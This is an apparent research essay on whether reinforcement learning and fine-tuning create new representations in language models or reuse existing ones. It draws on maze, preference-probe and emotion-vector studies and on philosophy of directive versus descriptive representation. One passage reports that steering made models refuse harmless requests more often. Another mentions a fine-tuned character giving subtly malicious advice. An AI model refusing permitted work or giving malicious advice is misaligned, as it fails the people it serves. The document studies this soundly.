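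The problems used in reinforcement learning also matter. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them, while training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Some apparent disagreements may arise because researchers define combining skills differently. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. For example, a model that progresses from chains of two arithmetic problems to chains of five could be doing either.

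### Whether a new combination is a new representation

Pass@k measures outputs, and it can mislead about representations in both directions. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the solution in about one in a million attempts, and pass@1024 is about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem in 36% of single attempts. Judged by pass@k, the model has gained a new ability, but training may only have strengthened steps the base model could already perform.

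The opposite mistake is to infer from a nearly unchanged pass@64 that fine-tuning created no new representation. Suppose there are four methods, only one of which suits any given problem, and the base model can carry out all of them but picks one at random. It succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, so it will almost certainly solve every problem within 64 attempts. Training then forms a new feature that recognises which method a problem needs, and the model picks correctly every time. Pass@64 hardly changes, because picking at random was already enough to find the right method within 64 attempts.

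Even testing a skill on its own can fail to detect it. Some of Qu's models were trained on the second operation only in combinations. They scored almost zero on it alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions.

Whether combining existing operations counts as creating something new depends partly on where the model combines them. When a model writes out each step, the text holds the intermediate result, and the model can apply one familiar operation at a time. It needs to learn which step to take next, but it may not need a new representation of the combination. A macro leaves out the intermediate string, so to write bae → a, the letter-rewriting model has to get from bae to a within its activations.

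It could do this in at least two ways. One layer might compute the intermediate string bc and a later layer contract it to a. This would be recruitment, because an existing representation would feed into an existing operation by a new route. Or training might form a feature that recognises bae as a unit and connect it to a. That would be creation under the working test used here if no simple probe could find the feature in the base model, even though the rule follows logically from two older ones. The circuit experiment makes simple memorisation of strings unlikely in Qwen3-4B, but a general feature for "this part cancels out" could either have been in the base model already or have formed during training.

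Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the steps their models wrote but did not examine the underlying activations. Their model would be well suited to this because they control the pretraining data. Researchers could train probes to detect the intermediate string bc in the activations as the model writes a macro, then change that signal and see whether the answer changes. If it did, the macro would be running the old steps internally.

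## Reward training and existing representations of success and failure

Reward training could also affect how a model represents success and failure. If a base model already represents whether the plans of people in a text are succeeding, reward training might use that representation. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tested this in their maze experiment by giving models a goal with no emotional associations of its own.

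### A maze of office supplies

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models to move through a grid maze. The first experiments on emergent misalignment had trained models on insecure code, which already has bad associations. The researchers wanted to see what reward does without such associations, so they filled the maze with three office emoji. A triangular ruler brought a positive reward, a card index a negative one, and a receipt a very small penalty per step. They call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path. *Do bots feel bad?* compares the set-up to a text-based video game. The model doesn't see the whole maze, but gets a message each turn and replies with one of four directions.

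After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over choices that led to each kind of tile. Call the averages G, M and P. The vectors for Gold and Mold are then

v_G = G − (M + P)/2

v_M = M − (G + P)/2

They calculated control vectors in the same way from models that had never trained on the maze.

These vectors do not record the arrival of a reward. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in ordinary training of this kind, the reward changes the weights only after the model has processed its input, so it cannot affect how the model processes that input. Any sign of success or failure in the activations must therefore come from what the model computes as it chooses a move.

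### How opposite the two vectors are

The Gold and Mold vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine as low as −0.947. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports −0.948 from a separate training run. This suggests a single axis running from bad to good, but the method produces part of the opposition. If there were only two kinds of tile, the vectors would be G − M and M − G, which are exactly opposite in any model.

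When a reader raised this point, Han replied that the Path tiles were there mainly to make the test meaningful. They help, but each vector is still calculated by subtracting a pool that contains the other tile. Even if G, M and P were all equally far apart, with no special relationship between good and bad, the cosine would be −0.5.

Han also reported a stricter test, which subtracts only the Path average. If the three averages were equally far from one another, this test would give a cosine of +0.5, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. According to Han, the Path activations lie between the Gold and Mold activations, though the three form more of a triangle than a straight line. If Path is equally far from Gold and Mold, the pooled method's cosine of −0.947 corresponds to about −0.61 in the stricter test. The vectors are therefore opposed, but less strongly than the pooled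 figure suggests.

### What the vectors do outside the maze

The researchers then tested the vectors on material unrelated to the maze. The Mold vector promotes words for failure and impossibility, and it aligns with the model's representations of negative emotions. The Gold vector is roughly its opposite. The control vectors barely separate positive emotions from negative ones.

When the researchers steered a model with the Mold vector, it described itself more negatively, expressed less confidence and refused harmless requests more often. It also backtracked excessively, abandoning one line of reasoning after another. The Gold vector had the opposite effects.

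The axis also tracks whether a model's answers are correct. On mathematics problems and a broad multiple-choice exam, the Gold vector was more active on correct answers and the Mold vector on incorrect ones. This difference held among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis does not measure confidence alone.

The researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji to check whether the effects arose because rulers already had slightly better associations than card indexes. The effects were the same after the swap, and they also held in several model families and in variations of the maze.

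### An old axis with a new connection

The argument for recruitment relies on models that had not been trained on the maze. The researchers took vectors from trained models and applied them to these models, including one that had only been pretrained. The table shows what training changed.

| Test | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal | Yes | Yes |
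| The axis tracks correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| The axis tracks rewarded and punished tiles | No | Yes |

Steering a model along the axis before maze training affected a wide range of behaviour, whereas it should have had no particular effect if the training had created the axis. Only the axis's response to the tiles was new. Most crosscoder studies lack this kind of check.

The result does not rule out that the model also learned something new. A vector taken from a trained model could combine the existing axis with a new direction specific to the maze, and steering an untrained model would reveal only the existing part. Han accepts that the axis may be only part of what reward acts on.

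Rewards also don't seem to matter much, since most of the effects persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Perhaps any training that makes a model pursue one tile and avoid another recruits the axis. Swapping the emoji's rewards doesn't distinguish this explanation from one based on reward, because it also swaps which tile the model learns to pursue.

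The new connection may be specific to the maze, linking the axis to moves onto a ruler in that game rather than to rulers in general. Han had expected trained models to express a liking for the rewarded emoji in other contexts and included questions to test this. The answers were unclear. Han tentatively thinks there was no such effect, but the team did not study it rigorously.

The researchers use "welfare" to mean how well or badly things are going relative to a system's goals, as far as this shows in behaviour. They do not claim that the models experience anything. *Do bots feel bad?* argues that even a functional reading goes beyond the evidence, because the same results could come from a judgement that something is good, or from a representation of how a character feels.

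### Whether the trained model relies on the axis

Recruitment in the full sense requires a new downstream use, so the axis should help the trained model choose its moves. Li and colleagues tested something close to this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before and after maze training. In their version, an unavoidable wind carries the model onto a tile that either adds or subtracts 15 points. In half the runs, a message announces this three steps ahead. They computed an outcome direction by subtracting the average activation after bad outcomes from the average after good ones.

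| Measurement | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the accuracy in predicting future reward that depends on the direction | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect on moves when the direction is removed | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Discrimination kept when a direction from announced outcomes is applied to unannounced ones | 24% | 40% |

The second row is the most relevant. A model that expects a bad landing moves differently from one that expects a good landing. Removing the outcome direction at three layers hardly affected this difference before training, but removed about a fifth of it after training. Training also halved the difference, which inflates the percentage, but the absolute reduction still grew about fivefold. This is good evidence that training gave such a direction more influence over the model's choices. It is weaker evidence that a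 direction that existed before training gained this influence, because Li and colleagues calculated the direction separately for each version of the model. They also studied only one training run.

Their results are a reason for caution about steering. Before maze training, adding the direction changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. Yet the model hardly depended on the direction when it responded to an announcement. Similarly, the maze vectors can make an untrained model refuse or backtrack, but they may not be what normally causes it to. The axis tracks correct answers in untrained models, so it is naturally active there, but this doesn't show that refusals or backtracking depend on it.

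The outcome direction also responds to what was announced beforehand. Li and colleagues edited transcripts so that an announcement promised the opposite of what then happened. One turn after the landing, this reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes. Editing the report of where the model had landed removed less than a fifth of the difference. Some theories of emotion would predict this, because according to them how good an outcome feels depends on what one expected. But the announcement's influence makes the direction unreliable as a simple gauge of success.

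Preference training seems to make a similar connection, though a weak one. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction linked to a model's confidence in its own work. The researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick one arbitrary word over three or four others. The share of trials in which the direction was most active on the preferred word rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%. In ten more models trained to avoid a word, the share of trials in which the direction was least active on that word rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

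### Probes for what a model prefers

Outside a maze, ordinary assistants also choose some tasks over others. Gilg, working with Butlin, looked for the internal basis of these preferences in Gemma 3 27B. They sought evaluative representations, which encode how favourable something is to the model in its current context and help determine what it chooses. A representation of "this is a mathematics problem" is descriptive, even if the model prefers mathematics.

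In the first report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg gave the model pairs of tasks and let it complete whichever it chose. Each task then received a utility μ, fitted so that the probability of choosing task A over task B is

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. A linear probe then learned to predict the utility of a task from the activations on that task alone. Its predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured utilities, and 0.82 for tasks on subjects left out of its training.

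A probe could achieve this by recognising types of task that the model tends to like. To test this, Gilg changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. An instruction such as "You hate cheese" shifted both the model's choices and the probe's scores, with a correlation of 0.95 on the affected tasks. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in whether one sentence expressed enthusiasm or distaste for some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that subject had the largest change in probe score out of 50 tasks.

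The follow-up, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), studies personas, the characters a model can write as, of which the helpful assistant is the default. When the researchers told Gemma to be a cruel character called Damien Kross, its preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the cruel character's preferences, with a weak correlation of 0.24. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, the correlation should have been negative. In the first report, the assistant's probe had failed on the same character, with a correlation of −0.16, though it reached 0.73 and 0.74 for two milder personas. Transfer between personas is evidently partial and depends on the details of the method.

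The two reports also differ on how much the preference direction affects choices. In the first, adding it to the activations on one task and subtracting it on the other shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though Gilg had selected pairs on which the model was undecided. In the second, the probability that Gemma chose the favoured task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99 across the steering range. The main intervention in the second report was at layer 23, where the effect peaks, while the first used a direction from layer 31, where the probe predicts best. The second also used stronger steering, and the researchers chose the final range after seeing some of the results.

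Steering with the assistant's direction also controlled the choices of all six other personas, and it could make the cruel character choose a benign task. This suggests that the direction does more than make the model follow its persona instructions more closely. In Qwen 3.5 122B, probes predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering had no comparable effect, so the strong causal evidence is limited to Gemma.

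### Whether fine-tuning can create new preferences

One of Gilg and colleagues' experiments may be evidence that fine-tuning can create new representations. They fine-tuned the Qwen model to be a sadist. A probe for the assistant's preferences then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and a probe for the sadist's preferences had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Each probe worked well on its own persona, with correlations of 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the assistant's, instead of reweighting the same direction.

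This difference could be due to the model rather than to fine-tuning, because the typical correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted personas come from Gemma. Character training in Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite result. A probe trained on the original assistant predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters it was tested on better than the assistant's own preferences did. One character had learned to give subtly malicious advice. Its preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the assistant's, but 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

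Even a complete failure to transfer would not show that fine-tuning had created the sadist's preference representation, because the base model may already have had one for cruel characters. Testing this would require training a probe on the fine-tuned sadist and applying it to the base model as it writes a cruel character.

### Persona modelling or reinforcement learning

Butlin suggests that evaluative representations in language models, such as the ones Gilg found, come more from persona modelling than from reinforcement learning. On this view, the model represents what the assistant wants the same way it already represented what characters in a text want. The persona experiments fit this view well, because a short instruction can change both the model's choices and the probe's scores within a single conversation, without further training.

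Gilg's first report compared the fine-tuned Gemma with its base version more directly. A probe on the base model's activations predicted the fine-tuned model's preferences on unfamiliar subjects with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the fine-tuned model's own activations. The base model therefore had much of the relevant information, but so does the text of the task. A small text-embedding model, which only turns text into a vector, reached 0.35, and a larger one nearly matched the base model. The base model's score is therefore little evidence that it evaluates anything.

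Gilg considers two explanations, that base models may already represent what their current character values, or that they may have complex descriptive features that correlate with value and that fine-tuning turns into evaluative ones. The gap between the two Gemma versions was largest for harmful requests and other sensitive subjects, and for mathematics and coding, all of which developers focus on in fine-tuning. This does not establish which explanation is correct. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to collect information at the start of its turn, where Gilg read the fine-tuned model's activations. Gilg read the base model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

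The maze study is compatible with Butlin's suggestion, because it found the welfare axis in a model that had only been pretrained. Pretraining could supply the axis, and later training could determine what activates it.

### Emotion concepts before and after fine-tuning

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made a similar comparison for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. These vectors affect the model's stated preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations on the words for an activity raised the activity's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise choices, by 212 points on average, and adding the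 "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The same vectors are also active for the emotions of users and fictional characters, and the researchers found no separate set for the assistant's emotions.

They then applied these vectors to both the base model and the fine-tuned one, just before the assistant's reply. The two models' emotion profiles correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Fine-tuning made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. These shifts were similar for both kinds of question (correlation 0.90), so most of the change resembles the fairly constant offset that DPO produced in GPT-2.

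This result looks like reweighting, but the method could hardly have shown anything else, because Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both models and did not measure whether fine-tuning had changed the directions. They assumed that the vectors keep their meaning, and they consider this assumption consistent with the results. The comparison would have missed a new emotion-like state in the finished model, just as a frozen dictionary misses a new feature.

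Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, avoided part of this problem by calculating the vectors from a base model, Gemma 2 27B. The vectors' main pleasant-to-unpleasant dimension correlated with human ratings of the emotions at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A base model can therefore have this structure without assistant training, although Claude wrote the stories it processed.

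The structure might also come largely from vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaging fixed word vectors, without running a language model on the story, reproduces much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded, even when the stories never name the emotion. Steering results are harder to explain this way. The maze study is stronger on this point than Hollowell's comparison because its vectors also changed the behaviour of a model that had only been pretrained.

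Sofroniew and colleagues also directly compared the base and finished models' preferences across the 64 activities and found them highly correlated. The exception was misaligned and unsafe tasks, for which the finished model consistently showed a weaker preference.

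## What makes a representation directive rather than descriptive

Beliefs and desires both influence what an animal does, so evidence that a state influences behaviour does not show which of the two it resembles. A thirsty animal walks to a pond because it wants water and because it believes there is water in the pond. In the shopping list example, the shopper decided whether to change the list or the bag when they didn't match. Nobody inside a brain makes that decision, so philosophers have looked for the difference between beliefs and desires in what a state does and how it came to do it.

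### Functions, producers and consumers

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which the content of a state depends on what evolution or learning preserved it for. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, sets out the most widespread version, based on Millikan's work. It defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, favoured earlier traits of the same kind. Kidneys have the function of filtering waste from the blood because that is how earlier kidneys helped their owners survive. A trait need not perform its function often, so sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though most never meet one.

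Functions help explain how a representation can be wrong, because a state can fail to fulfil its function. If a state instead represented whatever caused it, it could never be mistaken.

A representation has a producer, which makes it in response to circumstances, and a consumer, which uses it to do something. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hide. The producer is the mechanism that makes the splash, and the consumers are the mechanisms in the other beavers that respond to it. Hiding takes time and energy, and in the past it was worthwhile only when there was danger. The splash therefore represents danger, and a splash made when there is no danger is an error.

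The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. Red-backed salamanders forage less when they smell chemicals from snakes. The internal state that causes this represents a nearby predator, not just a smell, because foraging less helped only when a predator was nearby.

For Millikan, a directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. Desires qualify even if most go unfulfilled, because the mechanisms that form and use them survived by sometimes fulfilling them.

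A descriptive representation represents a condition that must already hold for the consumer's response to succeed by design rather than by luck. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet might use the belief to stay dry or to work out whether a friend has returned the umbrella. These uses have different results, but either one succeeds by design only if the umbrella is there.

### The hen's call and the bee's dance

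Some simple signals meet both definitions. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call directs the chicks to come, because evolution preserved it for that effect. It also describes food as present, because coming helps the chicks only if there is food. Millikan calls such a signal a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The call leads straight to action, so the chicks do not need to form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

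The honeybee's dance works in a similar way. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance that varies with the nectar's direction and distance. A dance that corresponds to nectar 800 metres away in the direction of the sun describes nectar as being there and directs other bees to fly there. If the nectar had been somewhere else, both the descriptive and the directive content would have been different.

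The link between dance and flight may be less direct than this suggests. Millikan mentions evidence that a dance makes a bee mark the place on an internal map, and that bees ignore a dance that indicates nectar where they know there is a large body of water. She argues that the dance still counts as a pushmi-pullyu representation if bees only ever use the mark to fly to that place.

Purely descriptive and purely directive states require more of an animal than pushmi-pullyu representations do. The animal must combine facts with goals before it can act on either, which takes some capacity for practical inference. Having separate states also lets it store information it has no use for yet and keep goals it does not yet know how to achieve. Millikan therefore expects pushmi-pullyu representations to have evolved before separate beliefs and desires.

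Human intentions may still be representations of the older kind, which both describe and direct. Someone who intends to travel on Friday also makes other plans on the assumption that they will be away that day. Millikan suggests that the brain uses one representation for both purposes because a second copy would waste space. The bee's dance describes where nectar is and directs a flight, whereas the intention describes and directs the same thing, the trip on Friday.

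### Does every representation do both?

Artiga argues that this account cannot explain how pure beliefs and desires arose, because it makes every representation pushmi-pullyu. The argument has four steps:

1. Every representation stands between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions.
2. The representation is supposed to make the consumer produce some effect E, and some condition S explains why E was useful.
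3. S is therefore what the representation describes.
4. If directive content is whatever effect a representation is supposed to have on its consumer, the representation also directs E.

The first two steps follow from the theory's account of what a representation is, so a purely descriptive or purely directive representation would be impossible. This is awkward for the theory, because the main reason for giving simple signals directive content was to explain how purely directive states, such as desires, arise.

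Artiga argues that a state can be directive even when it leads to no particular response. Suppose that beavers reacted to a splash in many ways, some by hiding and others by running, guarding the burrow or attacking. One might object that the splash would then be purely descriptive, since it would still represent danger but would no longer seem to direct anything. But on Artiga's account, the splash represents danger only because danger explains why this particular set of responses was useful. A definite set of responses is therefore needed to determine what the splash describes, and the same set can determine what it directs, which is to hide or run or guard or attack.

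Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, rejects this last step. The fact that an animal did one of many different things is unlikely to explain why a particular outcome occurred or why evolution or learning preserved it. A plausible account of the animal's internal processing also would not include a step that represents such a fact. Shea thinks Millikan could give a similar reply, because in her theory content depends on the most direct explanation of the consumer's success. Millikan has since replied that Artiga's argument misunderstands her position.

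One could also keep pushmi-pullyu representations even if they conflict with teleosemantics. They explain how very simple organisms adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, so a conflict would count against teleosemantics. But this defence alone does not explain how purely directive states arise.

Shea's reply deals well with the long list of responses, but it doesn't address the other half of Artiga's argument, that a desire would also describe whatever conditions its fulfilment depends on. Shea's own definitions help answer this.

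### Shea's definitions

These definitions start from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. Getting food is a task function for a rat. The definitions do not require a producer and a consumer, so they are easier to apply to a brain with many interacting parts. Suppose an internal state R correlates with a condition C, and the system uses that correlation.

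- R is **directive**, with the content "produce C", if R's producing C is part of the explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- R is **descriptive**, with the content "C obtains", if C's obtaining when R is active is part of that explanation, and the explanation does not go through R's producing C.

In both cases the explanation has to be what Shea calls unmediated, meaning that it relies on R's correlation with C itself and not on some further correlation. The definitions fit the intuition that activating a directive state would be pointless if C already held, whereas the point of activating a descriptive state is that C already holds, or probably will by the time the system's behaviour takes effect.

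Without the final condition in the second definition, every directive state would also describe its own success. For example, the fact that the animal gets sugar helps explain why learning preserved a state with the content "get sugar", so that state would also describe the animal as getting sugar. The condition rules this out because the explanation depends on the state having caused the animal to get sugar.

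The rest of Artiga's argument fails because R must correlate with C. A desire for sugar can succeed only if sugar is within reach, but it can be just as active when there is none. It carries no information that sugar is there, so it does not describe sugar as being there.

Shea takes a state's content to depend on what explains success, which need not be what caused the state. For example, patches of light might attract flies and also activate cells in a frog's eye before the flies arrive. The cells could still represent where the flies are, if that explains why the frog's response is useful. Shea therefore resists the seemingly simpler definition, on which a state is descriptive if the environment causes it and directive if it causes behaviour.

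A state can also meet both definitions by having two separate uses. When someone holds out their right arm, muscles in the legs and pelvis tense to keep the body balanced. They tense before the brain senses the arm moving, because they respond to the same motor command that raises the arm. The command directs the arm to rise. It also describes the arm as about to rise, because the adjustments keep the person upright only if the arm does rise. This descriptive use does not depend on the command causing the movement, since the adjustments would work just as well if the state had only detected some other sign that the arm was about to rise.

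### One place cell in two roles

A place cell in a rat's hippocampus is active when the rat is in a particular location. The rat can also activate these cells in sequence without moving, which lets it compare routes to a place where it has found food and choose the shortest. Shea uses these cells to show how a single representation could be descriptive at one time and directive at another, given an assumption about how the rat follows its chosen route.

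Suppose the rat is at location x, and the next two places on its route are y and z. The cell for x is active because of what the rat senses. The cell for y becomes active as a target. The brain computes the difference between x and y, and the rat moves to reduce it. While the cell for y is the target, its content is "move to y". When the rat arrives, its senses activate the same cell, whose content is now "I am at y", and the cell for z becomes the new target.

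The cell stands for location y both when it signals the rat's position and when it serves as a target. When it signals position, it helps the rat find food because the rat is at y, and a mismatch between the cell's activity and the rat's location is an error in the cell's activity. When it serves as a target, it helps by bringing the rat to y, and the rat should correct a mismatch by moving.

Shea only supposes that rats have the target mechanism. Dan Ryder's SINBAD model of learning in the brain is another example. Its cells learn which things tend to occur together, so activity in one cell can predict activity in another. The model can also take one cell as a target and adjust the others until their values would produce that target. In Shea's example, a cell for getting hot water might lead to one for turning the left-hand tap, which the system can act on directly.

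However, Shea warns against assuming that a system can always reuse a representation in this way. Such reuse is a plausible hypothesis about human beliefs and desires, but many simpler systems use separate states. In one model of motor control, a mechanism uses a copy of the motor command to predict the resulting state of the body. The prediction is a separate state, so the command remains purely directive. In another of Shea's cases, an animal chooses left or right according to either the colour or the movement of a display. Some states in its brain describe the display and others direct the choice, but none does both.

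Reusing the cell for y as a goal requires additional machinery to activate it when the rat is elsewhere, compare it with the cell for the rat's present position, and turn the difference into movement. Without this machinery, a rat could have an excellent representation of being at y and still be unable to use it as a goal.

### How learning gives an old state a new effect

Fred Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) proposes an account of how learning can give an existing state control over behaviour. Lockery and Stich's *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989) illustrates this account with a rat that learns to press a bar when a light is on, because pressing produces food only then.

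Dretske starts from indication, which is reliable correlation, as when smoke indicates fire. Before training, some internal state of the rat, C, already indicates that the light is on, and other states indicate other things, such as sounds. None of these states makes the rat press the bar. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on, and gets food. With repetition, C gradually comes to cause the pressing movement, M.

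C gains control over M because it indicates the light. If a sound had determined when pressing produced food, the state indicating that sound would have gained control instead. Dretske says that learning has "recruited" C as a cause of M, and that this gives C the function of indicating the light. Because C can now fail to fulfil that function, it represents the light and no longer merely correlates with it.

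This explains why C causes M, not what sets off a particular press. Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a thermostat connected to a garage door. On a hot day, the rise in temperature opens the door, and Dretske calls that rise the triggering cause. But it does not explain why the thermostat is connected to the door rather than the furnace. If the owner wired it that way because opening the door cools the house, that reason is the structuring cause. In the trained rat, the light triggers each press, while the fact that C indicated the light during training helps explain why C causes pressing.

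Learning can strengthen a connection that already exists instead of creating a new one. The sea slug *Aplysia* draws in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the motor neuron becomes stronger. Lockery and Stich argue that this fits Dretske's account just as well, because what matters is why learning selected this connection and not another. Dretske's notion of recruitment therefore includes some changes that would count as reweighting in a language model.

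After training, C is like a very simple belief that the light is on, which Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, calls a proto-belief. Like the hostility feature in the toy model, C has gained a new effect without becoming a desire for what it represents. Pressing the bar does not turn on the light, and C helps the rat get food because the light is already on.

C may also have become directive in another way. Artiga treats a rat conditioned to press a lever when a light comes on as a clear case of a pushmi-pullyu representation. But C would direct the rat to press the lever, not to make the light come on. Learning can therefore give a descriptive state directive content without making it direct the animal to bring about the condition it describes.

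In Dretske's account, the rat's desire for food helps explain why learning recruited C, but is not itself the recruited state. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains that Dretske identifies a pure desire for some outcome with a tendency to form a link between an indicator and a movement when the movement leads to that outcome. In the rat, this tendency allows food to strengthen the link between C and pressing.

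Ludwig objects that C acquires its content too late to explain the behaviour. C gets the function of indicating the light only by coming to cause M, so having that function cannot explain why C came to cause M. C came to cause M because it already indicated the light. A defender might answer that mentioning the content is a way of referring to this earlier fact, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just mention the earlier fact. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails to produce representation, though parts of the failure suggest how to build a better theory.

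Ludwig's objection is a serious problem for Dretske's main aim of showing that beliefs explain behaviour because of what they represent. It is much less of a problem for the account of learning. Even if C's content explains nothing, C still gained control of the movement because it indicated the light.

Stich also argues that it is unclear what C represents. When the experimenter closes a switch, the light comes on and a second switch closes, connecting the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing will now produce food. Stich thinks the idea of a function doesn't determine which of these C represents. This uncertainty matters less for the distinction between describing and directing, because all of these conditions hold before the rat presses, so C describes whichever one it represents rather than bringing it about.

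### Ward's condition

A state can reliably produce a result without representing it. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they are not an instruction to the blood. The firing of a motoneuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract, but it need not represent a command. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such states triggers and asks what distinguishes them from directive representations.

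According to Ward, a state that shapes behaviour is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to some outcome and can do so through different behaviours. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex might lead to grasping with different combinations of fingers, depending on the object's shape and the hand's starting position. If the state always produced the same movement, a simple causal explanation would be enough. Because the movements vary while the outcome stays the same, it helps to say that the state represents grasping.

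The state only has to be capable of this flexibility. A monkey might always grasp the same way because nothing has ever obstructed it. Its premotor state still qualifies if it would produce a grasp with the remaining fingers after the monkey lost one.

The contribution also has to be specific, which means roughly that small changes to the state produce corresponding changes in the outcome. This excludes states that merely make an outcome possible. Some states of the cerebellum maintain balance, and throwing a ball requires balance, but these states do not represent throwing.

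The bee's dance meets Ward's condition because the same dance can lead to different flight patterns, depending on the wind, that all take the bee to the nectar. The place cell, when it serves as a target, would also meet the condition if the rat could reach y from several directions or get around an obstacle. The state that makes the trained rat press the bar would meet it if the rat could press with its other paw after an injury. Even then, the outcome it represented would be pressing the bar.

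Ward compares this view with that of Carolyn Price (2001), who also argued that philosophers should attribute directive content only where it helps explain behaviour. On one reading of Price's account, a system has directive content if its movements serve different functions on different occasions, as when someone raises an arm to wave to a friend or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that this ignores what happens inside the system. The beating of a bacterium's flagellum can carry it towards food or away from danger, but that alone does not show that the bacterium represents either goal.

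On another reading, several internal states must be able to produce the same movement, and the movement's function depends on which state produced it. This reading takes the system's internals into account, but it reverses Ward's condition, which requires that one state be able to produce several behaviours.

The difference matters for an animal with a mechanism that always guides it back to its birthplace to mate. Price denies that the mechanism represents a goal, because its movements always have the same function. Ward would say it does if the same state could make the animal swim in water and fly in air. Ward's verdict is more plausible, because having only one destination does not make that destination easier to reach in changing conditions.

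Shea takes Price to require, much as Ward does, that a directive state produce its outcome through a range of behaviours. He objects that this excludes motor commands for fixed movements, which are important in explaining behaviour. By Shea's definitions, such a command is directive if its producing the movement helps explain the system's success. Ward accepts that her own condition excludes much of what neuroscientists call representation, and thinks that they use the term too freely. Shea and Ward therefore disagree about the simplest motor commands, but both would count a state as directive if it brings an animal to its goal by whatever route is open.

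Ward's condition depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motoneuron can release its neurotransmitter at different points on a muscle. If these counted as different behaviours, the states that produce them would count as representations. One reply Ward considers is to let the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation depends on what researchers want to explain. Another is to count two behaviours as different only if the consumer treats them differently. Ward acknowledges that this might be circular, because the consumer's responses could define both the behaviours and the flexibility.

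The condition also seems to conflict with a common view, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, that a signal is more directive the more closely it is tied to behaviour. On this view, a signal is an order if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and information if the receiver has to decide what to do. Ward replies that people who hold this view assume the signal is a representation and ask only which kind it is. A signal can also be closely tied to an outcome without being tied to particular movements. An order to attack by sea leaves the crew no choice about whether to attack, but they still have to steer according to the wind.

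## Whether fine-tuning turns descriptive representations into directive ones

Pretraining keeps internal states that track the text and what it is about, because they help the model predict the text. On the theories just described, tracking those things is therefore the states' function. Reward training then changes the model according to the results of what it writes. If a state is kept because it brings about a rewarded outcome, bringing about that outcome becomes part of its function. By this argument, fine-tuning turns some descriptive representations into directive ones.

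It is less certain than it sounds that pretraining produces representations that describe the world. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) asks when next-token training selects for such representations. But the weakest step is the claim that reward training then makes them directive. Reward training may keep a state for some reason other than that it brings about what it represents. For example, the toy model's hostility feature still only describes hostility, even after it starts to trigger polite replies.

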